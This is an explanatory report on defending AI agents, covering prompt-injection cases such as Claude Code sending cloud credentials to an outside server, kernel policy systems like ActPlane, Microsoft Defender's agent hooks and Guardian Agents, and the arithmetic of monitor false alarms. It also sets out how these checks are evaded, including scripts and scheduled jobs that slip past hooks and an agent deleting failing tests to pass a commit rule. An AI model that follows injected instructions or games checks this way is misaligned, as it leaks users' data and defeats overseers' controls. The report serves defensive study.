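Consent to a task offers little protection if the user gives the agent a harmful task by accident. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary instructions and a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says the only defence that works here is to limit which files the agent can read and where it can send data.

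Such limits can also make most prompts unnecessary, and this approach has the best evidence behind it. The sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure harm, and its protection doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. Limits can also allow too much. Claude Cowork let its agent contact Anthropic's servers because the agent needed them to work, and an outside researcher showed that a hidden instruction could make the agent use this access to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

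Automatic review has more direct evidence on dangerous commands, but most of it comes from a company selling the product. It is most useful for actions that the limits allow but the user may not have wanted. The evidence for prompting only for irreversible actions is mainly what people say about their own habits. There is little evidence so far for asking users to consent to a task, beyond prototypes and the rate at which users reject plans.

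These measures can work together. If the invoice agent had the narrow folder and mail limits from the container example, the user would see a prompt only when it tried to go outside those limits, which might happen a few times a year.

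## Research systems that enforce agent policy in the operating system

Limits on folders and network addresses can't express a rule such as "run the tests before committing" (saving a set of changes to the project's history). The agent needs permission both to edit files and to commit, and the rule restricts only the order of its actions. Programmers write many such rules in plain English in instruction files, often called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which a coding agent reads when it starts work. The model usually follows these rules, but the files can't enforce them.

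Zheng and colleagues examined these files in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 instructions. They sorted the instructions by what a computer would have to check. They used language models for most of the sorting and had people review a sample.

| What a check would need | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that shows up outside the conversation | Explain the reasoning before making changes | 17% |
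| The contents of a file | Prefer one coding style to another | 38% |
| A single action | Never push changes directly to the main version | 29% |
| Several actions, linked by order or by data | Run all the tests before committing | 16% |

ActPlane, a Linux research system that the same team published in June 2026, is meant for the 607 instructions in the last two rows.

### What each checkpoint misses

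Checks on tool calls miss commands inside scripts, along with some other actions. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can become an action. By the researchers' analysis, a check in the harness covers five routes, while a kernel check could cover at least 13. The harness check misses, for example, a background process that keeps running after its tool call has ended, because that process makes no new tool calls. The coverage counts come mostly from studying designs, since the researchers tested only four of the routes.

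A kernel check covers more routes, but when an agent makes a commit, the check receives only the fact that a process ran `git` with the argument `commit`. The semantic gap is the missing information about what such an event means, including whether the user wanted it.

Part of this gap is practical for the rule about tests, because somebody has to work out which command runs the project's tests. Zheng and colleagues found that 74% of the instructions a computer could check left out details like this. Most of the missing details were facts about the project, so a security company couldn't write the rules in advance for everyone. Because the coding agent has usually read the project already, ActPlane lets the agent write the rule and has the kernel enforce it.

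### From a sentence to a kernel check

1. A language model reads the instruction and the project, then writes a rule in a small language designed for the purpose. The rule names whose actions it covers, the operation, the response, any exception, and a reason in plain English.
2. A compiler turns the rule into a compact table for ActPlane's checking code. This code runs inside the kernel through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs there after an automatic safety check.
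3. The checking code puts a label on the agent's process. Child processes inherit the label, which also passes to files that a labelled process writes and to other processes that later read them.
4. Whenever a process starts a program, uses a file or opens a network connection, the checking code compares its labels and recent history with the rules.
5. If the action breaks a rule, ActPlane responds in one of three ways. `block` refuses the operation before it happens, `kill` ends the process just after the operation, and `notify` lets the action go ahead. ActPlane also passes the written reason back to the agent.

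One of ActPlane's example rules comes from cc-connect, a project written in the programming language Go. The rule kills any `git commit` by the agent unless `go test` has finished successfully since the last change to a Go file.

| What the agent does | Can it commit afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Edits `server.go` | No |
| Runs `go test`, and a test fails | No |
| Fixes the bug and runs `go test` successfully | Yes |
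| Edits the README | Yes, because the rule covers only Go files |
| Edits `server.go` again | No |
| Puts `git commit` in a script and runs the script | No, because the script's processes carry the agent's label |

If the system refuses a commit, the agent receives a message with instructions to run the tests, and it can do so and try again. The rule applies only to the agent and the processes it starts, so the programmer can still commit from another window without running the tests.

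The rule checks less than the programmer intended. An agent can satisfy it by running `go test` on a single folder, or by deleting the failing test and then running `go test` successfully. ActPlane also recognises `git` by name, so a different program could make the commit without triggering the rule, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Rules the agent can't loosen

An agent that writes its own rules might write weak ones, and a prompt injection could make it do so deliberately. ActPlane handles this by giving higher authority to any rule that a trusted process loads before the agent starts, whoever wrote it. The agent's processes form a "policy domain" that inherits these rules. The agent can add rules for itself and for any sub-agents it launches, but a check in the kernel rejects any addition that would remove or weaken an inherited rule.

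An inherited rule may contain an exception, for instance for processes with a certain label. An agent could try to qualify by creating that label itself, so the kernel's check also refuses such additions.

If an attacker takes over the agent completely, the agent may have no rules of its own, but the inherited rules still apply. Zheng and colleagues claim safety guarantees only for rules loaded beforehand. They treat the agent's own rules as a way to help prevent honest mistakes.

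Labels never expire, so an agent that has accessed many files can end up blocked from ordinary work. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a new subprocess to clear the labels, but they don't explain how this would work when child processes inherit their parent's labels.

### ActPlane's own results

The main test used 38 rules from 15 projects, with five simulated coding sessions for each rule. Two sessions obeyed the rule, often narrowly, and three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a command hidden in a harmless-looking file. The researchers replayed every session under five different controls and let the agent take up to five more steps to see whether it would correct itself. A language model graded the outcomes, and the researchers agreed with its grade in every case they reviewed.

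| Control | Violations handled, out of 114 | Wrong interventions, out of 76 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without its explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane handled 75% of the violations, about twice as many as the best check on tool calls. A violation counted as handled if the control intervened and made the agent aware of the problem, so the 75% is not the share of violations ActPlane prevented. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, and ActPlane's lead came mainly from violations that used scripts or hidden commands. The researchers designed the test so that these made up two thirds of the violations. The lead would be smaller in work where agents rarely use scripts.

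It also intervened wrongly in 24% of the harmless sessions. Many of the harmless sessions were designed to come close to breaking a rule, so ordinary work would probably produce fewer false alarms. Of the 18 false alarms, 17 happened because the model had written a rule too broadly.

Without explanations, ActPlane still detected about as many violations, but the agent complied after only 31% of detections, compared with 98% when it received a reason. The agent cannot notice a `notify` rule that has no message, which may account for part of this difference and for the drop in wrong interventions.

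To test safety beyond programming, the team ran ActPlane on OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. An unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The unsafe actions it missed included harmful chat messages, harmful text written into files, and changes made inside another service, such as an upload.

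The 74% probably doesn't apply to prompt injection. A model wrote the rules for each task from its description, and tasks in this set require an unsafe act, so the danger is often in the description. There is no tax return or thief in the request for the invoice errand, so a model writing rules from it would have to guess what a stranger's PDF might contain.

Zheng and colleagues also tried ActPlane on 21 coding tasks, which they picked from a set of 217 because they contained rules ActPlane could enforce. Scores for doing what the user asked rose by about 10 points, but scores for following rules rose by only 3.

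ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel, which involves far more file activity, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100. No rule fired during these measurements.

### Outside tests of ActPlane

All of these figures come from ActPlane's developers. Two other teams have since run the software, but they measured different things and didn't repeat the main benchmark.

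In *ContractWarden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with one earlier version of ActPlane. ActPlane passed 9 of 19 security properties and failed 3, while the other 7 were partly met, unsupported or not really comparable. The total is weak evidence because, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, they chose properties that suited their own system and ran each test of ActPlane only once. Still, one gap matters for email. That version checked a process when it opened a network connection but not when it sent data, so a mail program that had connected before it read the tax return could still send it.

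Cui and colleagues also measured much larger slowdowns on programs that do little except open and read files. ActPlane added 33% to 61% to the running time in a virtual machine, and 137% to 179% on a faster physical computer. Their own system added 12% to 13% in the virtual machine and 36% to 62% on the physical computer. These numbers are compatible with ActPlane's 1.9%, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. A user would notice the slowdown mainly when the agent starts a job that handles thousands of files.

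Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 fixed actions under a newer version of ActPlane. It checked seven, stopped one of those, and missed the other eight. Seven of the missed actions were calls to tool servers, and the other was a type of network message that ActPlane was already known not to cover. A kernel check could in principle have covered these actions, but ActPlane had no hook for them. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three Linux kernel versions the team tried.

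None of this runs on the computers most people use. Someone could probably build a similar system for the Mac with Apple's Endpoint Security interface.

### Should agents write the rules?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated all 607 instructions into rules that compiled, at about three cents each, so cost is no obstacle. Two thirds of the rules' clauses only notify the agent. When the researchers gave the model evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane hadn't handled and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them. However, a programmer would have such evidence only after something had gone wrong.

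A rule that compiles can still be wrong, and a model may write a different rule each time. Gong and colleagues had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero. On a scale where 1 means identical, the policies scored 0.76 for overall similarity and 0.60 for similarity of meaning. Two people using the same app could therefore get different protection. Loading rules before the agent starts doesn't fix this, because the kernel protects them from the agent whether or not they are correct.

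ContractWarden, built by Cui and colleagues, leaves policy decisions to the user. The user first lists the files that matter. A model may then suggest one of three settings for each file: allow, deny, or "no egress", which lets the agent read the file but cuts off its network access afterwards. The user confirms every setting, and the agent's process can't start until the rules are in force. ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of its developers' tests, but those tests didn't measure whether people choose sensible settings. People approve most permission prompts, so they might also accept most of the model's suggestions. They would at least decide once, before the work begins, about files they had picked themselves.

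It is reasonable to have a person confirm a rule drafted by an agent when a mistake in it could do lasting harm. A poor rule about tax returns can lead to a leak that nobody can undo, while a poor rule about testing leads to an untested commit, which a programmer can revert.

### Checking the proposed action

Two other systems check an action when the agent proposes it, while its arguments are still readable.

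*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a proxy that intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks it against a policy file. The proxy then allows the call, denies it, or prompts the user. The default policy allows reading inside the project folder, denies access to stored login keys, and requires approval for commands that need administrator rights.

In a test on a Mac, AgentWall handled 13 of 14 scripted calls as expected. The other call, to delete a temporary folder, should have triggered a prompt, but AgentWall denied it because the beginning of the command matched a rule against deleting the whole disk. Decisions took 0.2 milliseconds on average.

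Aravind sent these calls to the proxy from a script, without an agent. The test shows that the software applies its rules quickly and mostly correctly, but it doesn't measure how well those rules suit a real agent's work. Aravind acknowledges that protection is weaker for actions that happen outside the proxy, such as those inside a script. The policy file is in the user's home folder and changes to it take effect immediately, so a script able to edit it might also loosen the policy.

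Unlike AgentWall and ActPlane, CSAgent, which Gong and colleagues published in September 2025, compares the agent's actions with the user's request. The rules that developers write for a function depend on the user's purpose. If the user wants to send a new email, the recipient must be explicitly provided. For an automatic reply, the original message must warrant a response, which rules out spam.

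A language model infers the purpose from the user's request while the agent is planning. Before each action, the harness requests a decision from a CSAgent service, which uses ordinary code to compare the proposed action with the rules for that purpose. Like Claude Code's auto mode, CSAgent would have a good chance of stopping the email to the thief in the invoice errand.

That depends partly on which sources CSAgent trusts. In their experiments, Gong and colleagues treated local files as trusted and web pages and email as untrusted, so an invoice in the Downloads folder would count as trusted even if a stranger wrote it. CSAgent also relies on the harness to request a decision, so it wouldn't separately check what a running script does.

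Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injections) | 1.97% | 48% |
| AgentBench (actions that didn't match the request) | 0.11% | Under 5% |
| AndroidWorld (actions that didn't match the request) | 1.21% | Under 5% |

The reported 99.36% defence rate comes from a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to the very low AgentBench figure. An ordinary average would be 98.9%, which is still very good. The overall figure for added delay, 6.8%, is more misleading, because the delay was 48% on the only benchmark with actual prompt injections.

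Without protection, 47% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, so the improvement was large. But the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 54% to 35%. Some of that drop occurred because the test ended a task at the first refusal, whereas a real user could have approved the action or let the agent try another way.

The developers of AgentWall and CSAgent produced all of these results themselves.

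### Linking a prompt to what followed

Other researchers try to explain an agent's actions instead of blocking them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the text passed between an agent and its model with a list of kernel events from the agent and the programs it starts. It copies the text from the encryption software on the computer, before outgoing text is encrypted and after incoming text is decrypted.

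AgentSight links a model's response to an event if the event follows within about half a second, comes from one of the agent's processes, or contains the same file name or command. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

In one case study, an agent had to build a program from a project whose README led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed it and sent a system file listing the computer's accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is three case studies, with no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

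AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same average slowdown from running AgentSight on three similar tasks, so the figure has some outside support.

Bao and colleagues also point out a gap in AgentSight. Suppose a hijacked agent writes a malicious script and tells the computer's scheduler to run it every hour. An hour later, the scheduler starts the script, which connects to the attacker. AgentSight doesn't link the script to the agent, because the scheduler isn't one of the agent's processes and more than half a second has passed.

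AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a number and attaches that number to the files the agent writes. Any process that later opens one of those files receives the number too. In their test, the researchers used these numbers to trace the scheduled script back to the prompt that had produced it. They also traced a command in one session to an instruction that an agent had planted in a project file during an earlier session. AgentLoupe slowed the agent by up to 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often it links the wrong events or misses a real link.

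In the invoice example, a record like this would narrow the semantic gap more than a kernel log can. A reviewer could find the user's request, the hidden line from the PDF and the model's decision next to the entry showing that the agent opened the tax return. But the second model analyses the record while the agent keeps working, so the email could easily be sent before that model raises an alarm. The record would also contain whatever the model received from the user and the documents, including the tax return if the agent read it.

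### A permitted email

Kernel rules can depend on the order of actions, where they happen and how data flows. A data-flow rule could stop the theft of the tax return if someone had named that file in advance. In ActPlane, the rule might let any process that has read the tax return contact only the language model's server. ContractWarden has no list of permitted addresses, so its "no egress" setting would also cut the agent off from a remote model.

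But this rule would also block harmless emails. If the agent opened the tax return by mistake while looking for invoices, it could no longer email the summary. And if the user asked the agent a week later to send the tax return to the accountant, the kernel would receive much the same events as in the theft, because in both cases a process reads the file and connects to the mail provider. The user's request and the recipient's address distinguish the two cases, but a kernel rule doesn't have access to either.

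*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) attributes this problem to the lack of a formal language that can express rules about ordinary speech and always lets a computer reach a definite answer. Existing systems use language models for such judgements, even though the models will sometimes be wrong.

CSAgent comes closest because it can compare the recipient with the request. But if the agent writes to the right accountant and attaches the tax return to the summary, the recipient rule would let the email through, since the user provided the recipient and has permission to send the file. The user might object, or might have been about to send the tax return anyway.

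## Security software that watches agents: Microsoft Defender, Agent 365 and Perception

A rule can distinguish a stolen tax return from one the user wanted to send only if somebody foresaw the difference, so companies also try to recognise harmful actions as they happen. Most already run endpoint security software, which its makers began adapting to agents in 2026. Microsoft now sells products ranging from a check on a single tool call to AI systems that supervise a company's other agents.

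### What security software normally looks for

By default, endpoint security software records which programs start, which commands started them, which files they open or change, and which network addresses they contact. It then compares these events with known attacks. Sometimes it finds a file that matches one that has harmed other computers. More often it looks for a suspicious sequence, such as a Word document that starts PowerShell, which then downloads and runs a program. This works fairly well because ordinary office programs rarely behave that way.

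A coding agent routinely starts PowerShell, downloads packages, reads settings files that contain passwords, and runs scripts it has just written. These events would suggest a break-in on an accountant's computer, but they are normal on a developer's laptop. A security team that received an alert for each one would soon set the software to ignore them.

In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) introduced the agent features of Microsoft's Defender security software by saying that local agents "run as ordinary processes" and that security staff have little context for working out what an agent did. Staff used to ask mainly whether a program was malicious. Pisinger, in *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, adds that they now also have to ask whether untrusted text is manipulating a program they trust.

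### Moving security software out of the kernel

Security products for Windows have traditionally installed a driver, code that runs inside the kernel, to block actions before they take effect. A faulty driver can crash the whole computer. In July 2024 a bad update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced the finished version of the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products rely less on kernel drivers. Apple made a similar change on the Mac in 2019.

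The most direct benefit is reliability, because a security product that fails outside the kernel is much less likely to crash the computer. That could matter for agents, since their makers release new versions every few weeks and security companies have to keep up. Having less code from outside companies in the kernel also makes it slightly easier to meet Anderson's condition that people must be able to verify an enforcement point.

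In exchange, those companies depend more on Microsoft for the events they receive. If Microsoft labeled each event with the agent that caused it, every security product could use the label, but if only Defender received it, Microsoft's competitors would be at a disadvantage. Either way, moving the software doesn't change what a file event means. A security product still needs information from the agent harness to find out what the agent has read and what it is about to do.

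### Defender's checks inside the agent

Defender gets that information through agent hooks. Microsoft introduced the feature, AI agent runtime protection, as a preview in June 2026. According to Microsoft's overview, Defender inspects the agent's activity at three points. For the invoice errand, it would receive the following:

| Agent hook | What Defender receives | In the invoice errand |
|---|---|---|
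| User prompt | The text the user submits | "Email a summary to my accountant" |
| Before a tool call | The call the agent is about to make | The request to read a PDF, and later the request to send an email |
| After a tool call | The tool's response | The text of the PDF, including the white line |

Defender scans each of these for prompt injection. It has the best chance of catching the attack when the tool returns the PDF's text, because that text contains the attacker's whole instruction and the agent hasn't acted on it yet. In a similar example from Microsoft, a coding agent looks up a project's documentation and gets a page containing hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents to an outside address. Defender detects the instructions in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves the computer.

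If Defender misses the white line, it could still catch the attack when the agent tries to send the email. The tool call would include the tax return and the thief's address, which the user never mentioned. Microsoft doesn't say whether Defender compares a tool call with the user's request, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. Without that comparison, an email with an attachment looks harmless.

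An administrator can run the feature in block or audit mode. In block mode, Defender stops the action and notifies the user both in the agent's window and through a Windows notification. The security team receives an alert that lists the affected agent and the programs that led to the event, which helps an analyst connect the tool call with ordinary system events. In audit mode, Defender lets the action continue and only records it.

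In its setup guide, Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few computers, reviewing the alerts for one or two weeks and reporting any false ones. This is sensible, but the feature gives no protection in audit mode. Alerts in that mode are marked "Informational" so that analysts can review them without treating each one as an active threat. An agent could therefore send out a tax return before anyone reviews the alert.

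Runtime protection is also mainly a defence against prompt injection. If the agent makes a mistake or pursues something nobody asked for, the scan may miss it because there is no malicious instruction to detect.

Defender's tamper protection prevents unauthorised changes to the setting that turns the feature on, so that setting is better protected than a rule in a settings file that the agent can edit.

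### Agents with and without hooks

In June 2026, runtime protection supported only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two coding agents that work in the terminal. Miller (2026), an analyst who follows Microsoft's products, called this "a narrow but important range" in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*. He also pointed out that the new features were unavailable to companies using another maker's endpoint security product.

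Appel's *Configure AI agent runtime protection (Preview) with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* gives a later, longer list of agents with hook support. It adds GitHub's Copilot app, the coding mode of Claude's desktop app, and the Copilot and Claude Code extensions for the code editor VS Code.

For a few agents that offer no hooks, Defender can use network inspection instead, which checks the traffic between the agent and the company that runs its model for prompt injection. Appel lists OpenClaw, the Ollama desktop app and two versions of ChatGPT's desktop app. An agent that offers no hooks and isn't on this list gets no runtime protection, though Defender's ordinary monitoring of files and processes still applies to it.

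The preview ran only on computers that received test versions of Defender's updates, and Appel advised using it on a couple of test machines. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft targets AI era threats* (2026) still described it as a public preview in late July. In November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced an extension of runtime protection for local agents on Windows, though it is unclear whether the feature left preview then.

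Other companies sell similar controls. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* describes rules that administrators can write to restrict commands, file access, MCP tools and network requests in agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity. A rule can deny the action or pause the agent until the user approves it, though users who have already approved many requests may review new ones less carefully. AGAT Software, a smaller company, sells a product that installs hook files for Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot and other agents, and the user picks which agents to cover during installation.

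These products all depend on agent makers to provide hooks and keep them working. An operating-system hook doesn't need their cooperation.

### Finding the agents that staff install

A company has to know an agent is there before it can protect the agent. Employees often install agents without asking, partly because many can be installed with a single command and without administrator rights. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender automatically searches managed computers for agents it supports and for the MCP servers they use.

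The discovery feature recognised more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS when it appeared in June. In October Microsoft added 35 more, for a total of 60, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*. The list includes coding agents, desktop assistants and programs that run models on the user's own machine. By mid-November Microsoft had declared the feature generally available.

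For each agent, Shteinberg writes, Defender shows the security team the user's identity, the device, the connected MCP servers, and settings such as whether the agent approves its own actions. An analyst could search for every agent that approves its own actions on the computer of someone with access to the company's live systems. Defender can also raise an alert when a new agent with those settings appears. This is a good use of monitoring because the analyst doesn't have to judge individual actions and has days to respond.

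Defender also maps what each agent could reach. In one of Shteinberg's examples, an employee's ChatGPT desktop app is linked to an Amazon cloud account. The agent has no cloud permissions of its own, but through that account it could reach stored files, servers and an encryption key. Someone who examined only the employee's laptop would probably miss this. The map shows only what the agent could reach, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent has stolen anything.

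Companies can also ban the agents they discover. @IT's *MicrosoftがAIエージェント管理で新製品 「野良AI」使用者の特定、ブロックに対応* (2026) reports that from May 2026, companies in an early-access programme could identify computers running OpenClaw and block the usual ways of starting it. Microsoft put this control on a page called "Shadow AI", a common term for AI tools that employees use without their IT department's approval. Companies can easily enforce bans on agents they know about, but the bans may push some employees towards less familiar ones.

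### Agent 365: a register of agents

A large company may have agents on laptops, agents in its cloud services and agents inside software it rents from others. Microsoft's product for keeping track of them all is Agent 365, which went on general sale on 1 May 2026. At its centre is a registry where IT and security staff can look up the company's agents. (This is separate from Windows' on-device registry, which lists the tools on one computer.)

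The registry can include local agents that Defender discovers and agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) describes related controls in Purview, Microsoft's product for protecting company data. These controls can detect when a coding agent handles sensitive data, apply protections to risky prompts and keep an audit log of the agent's activity. A tool like this might identify the tax return by its contents, which neither a folder permission nor a scan for hidden instructions would do.

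Agent 365 can also check some of an agent's tool calls before they run. In a preview that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, these calls go through a gateway and Defender evaluates them. Trent explains in a setup guide that this covers tools registered with Agent 365. Defender has separate runtime protection for local agents. A company with both kinds of agent therefore has to set up two checks, even though it can see all its agents in a single list.

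In October, Microsoft said it would extend Entra to give local agents their own identities, including unregistered agents that Defender had only just discovered. According to Help Net Security, a company could then apply a policy to an agent whose maker had never worked with Microsoft. That would improve on the containers Microsoft released the same month, which an agent's developer has to build in.

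### Permissions that shrink with the task

The October announcement also included Dynamic Permissions, which gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task. That authority can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends, while the user's own access stays the same. The agent can't obtain access that its user lacks, and a high-impact action can require a person's approval.

In the invoice errand, the agent might get permission to read this month's invoices and write to the accountant, and both permissions would end once it had sent the summary. This would fix a problem with stored consent, where a click in March still counts in June. Such a permission also resembles one of Hardy's capabilities. But the published descriptions don't explain how Microsoft turns the user's sentence into those permissions.

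Narrow permissions also leave some risk. Help Net Security describes an agent with appropriate access that reads a malicious instruction in an outside document and then tries to do something unrelated to its task. To address this, Microsoft keeps reassessing the agent while it works. Its Dynamic Agent Risk feature combines information about the agent's settings, the data it can reach and what it has done so far, and looks for signs that its actions are drifting from what the user or the company intended.

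As the risk rises, the system can restrict the agent step by step:

1. It can let the agent keep reading but stop it from changing anything.
2. It can narrow the data and network addresses the agent can reach, or shorten the time it has access.
3. It can require a person to approve the next action.
4. At the highest levels, it can isolate the agent or stop it.

Suppose an agent that processes expense claims reads a suspicious instruction and attempts something unrelated. The system could take away its authority to approve expenses but still let it review them. This is better than having to choose between allowing everything and shutting the agent down, because security staff hesitate to shut down an agent that a whole department relies on. They can accept a few mistaken restrictions if each one disrupts little work.

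Whether it works in time depends on the task. An expense agent that handles claims all day leaves time for a risk score to rise. The invoice agent might read the white text and send the email within seconds, and the score would have to change between those two steps.

### Agents that supervise other agents

Few companies have enough staff to watch thousands of agents, so Microsoft wants other agents to do it. In July 2026 it announced Project Perception, a system of AI agents for security work. Red agents look for weaknesses as an attacker would, blue agents investigate suspicious activity, and green agents fix problems. "You need agents to fight agents", David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, told the launch audience, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026).

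On 19 October Microsoft extended Perception with Guardian Agents, which supervise the agents a company uses for its ordinary work. They help security staff understand why an agent's risk has changed, collect the evidence, and recommend or apply restrictions. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* reports that Guardian Agents can moderate "every action of every agent" around the clock. People keep control of objectives and decisions with serious consequences.

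The main arguments for using AI in this role are speed and volume. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* explains that people can't keep up with agents that act at machine speed. A language model can also read a prompt, a document and a tool call together and judge whether they are consistent, which isn't possible by checking events against a list of suspicious ones. In principle, a Guardian Agent could detect that an agent had attached a tax return when the user asked for a summary of invoices.

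Still, the supervisor is a language model too, so it can misjudge a situation just as the agents below it can. A document that misled an agent might also mislead a supervisor that reads it. Anthropic kept file contents away from the auto mode classifier for this reason, and the press accounts of Guardian Agents don't mention a comparable measure.

A Guardian Agent that can only tighten restrictions might interrupt someone's work by mistake, but one that can also approve actions or restore permissions might mistakenly allow something harmful. Microsoft says that Guardian Agents work within policies set by people, and that ordinary, predictable software enforces their limits. With this design, a company doesn't have to trust a Guardian Agent completely, provided that the policies stop it from loosening important restrictions.

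Help Net Security's account gives no release date for Guardian Agents. At Ignite in November, Microsoft released several other agents from the same system, now called Microsoft Perception. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) lists agents that sort alerts, investigate attacks, write detection rules and gather information about threats. Security analysts already did these jobs, and the work is easier to check than the supervision of other agents because an analyst can compare the agent's conclusion with their own.

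### Who should have authority over a model

Nine days before the October announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay on the thinking behind it. He argued that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, much like employees with wide access, who can cause damage without being malicious. Companies already manage that risk by establishing who each employee is, limiting their privileges, keeping records and separating sensitive systems.

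NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) quotes Nadella as writing, "We need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The supplier provides the model's abilities, but the company using the model should decide what it can access and do. The model should not be able to give itself more permissions. An authorised person should be able to stop it mid-task, and there should be a record of what happened that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

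His main reason is that nobody can yet explain a model's behaviour well enough to rely on it. Engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a piece of code, but they can't reliably trace a model's action to particular training data or internal settings. According to Clubic's *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire*, Nadella draws on a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms that control its permissions. This principle essentially combines the first two of Anderson's three conditions.

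Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, said that the most advanced models "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them. Her reason was that training rewards models for achieving results but doesn't teach them an organisation's norms or judgement.

An obvious objection is that Microsoft sells both AI agents and the tools it recommends for controlling them. It builds its own models, invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, and sells Copilot agents alongside Defender, Entra, Agent 365 and Perception. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that a TechCrunch writer called the approach self-serving, since Microsoft would like customers to buy security from it rather than from the AI companies.

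The argument can be right despite the commercial motive behind it. When a company uses an Anthropic model under Microsoft's controls, one firm supplies the model and another controls it, which is a meaningful separation. If the model misbehaves, Microsoft has little reason to hide it, though it has some as an investor. Under30CEO compares the arrangement to hiring an outside auditor, because those who do the work shouldn't be the only ones to check it.

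The comparison works less well for a company that runs Microsoft's Copilot agents on Windows and has Microsoft's Guardian Agents supervise them, because an auditor that also did the client's bookkeeping would not usually be considered independent. Nadella's own principle seems to require such a company to use another firm for at least some of the checking. It might send the records to another firm's software, or have another firm test whether the controls work. This may be practical, since Perception has more than 500 connectors to other providers' products. But only companies that use Defender can use its features for inspecting agents.

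Nadella also gave a warning that applies to Guardian Agents. Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks* describes his example of a company in which one model does a task, another checks the work and a third monitors the process. The company may have only "nested black boxes", each as hard to inspect as the last, rather than three layers of protection. He recommends using different models to check each other and putting the critical controls outside all of them. Whether Guardian Agents meet this standard or repeat the problem depends on how much of the blocking they leave to a model's judgement.

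### Published detection rates

Microsoft's overview of runtime protection, its setup guide and Shteinberg's announcement give no detection or false-alarm rates. The press descriptions of Guardian Agents explain their purpose but include no test of how often these tools detect an agent doing something wrong.

Microsoft has published results for other security work, but they don't show how well its software supervises agents. At the July launch it reported that its security model, combined with a larger one from OpenAI, scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a test of work on software vulnerabilities. In 2025 it said that an agent for sorting reports of phishing emails had improved detection accuracy by up to 77%, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations*. Recognising a fraudulent email is a much narrower job than deciding whether an agent's action fits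 what its user wanted.

A company can estimate how many of Defender's alerts are false by running it in audit mode for two weeks and reviewing every alert. This doesn't work for missed attacks, because they produce no alerts. To estimate those, someone has to plant harmless test injections in documents that the agents will read and count how many Defender finds. The result would apply only to attacks similar to the ones planted.

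### The arithmetic of rare events

False alarms matter more than they might seem to, because nearly everything agents do is harmless. Suppose a company's agents take 2,000,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless ones. (These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real product.)

- True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
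- False alarms: 1,999,980 × 0.001, or about 2,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 19 ÷ 2,019, or about 0.9%

Fewer than one in a hundred alerts would lead an analyst to something harmful. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs 21 people checking alerts eight hours a day. They would be in much the same position as a programmer facing a long run of permission prompts, almost all of which are safe to approve.

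A better detector doesn't help much if it only catches more of the harmful actions:

| Harmful actions caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 2,019 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 2,020 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 219 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 39 | 49% |
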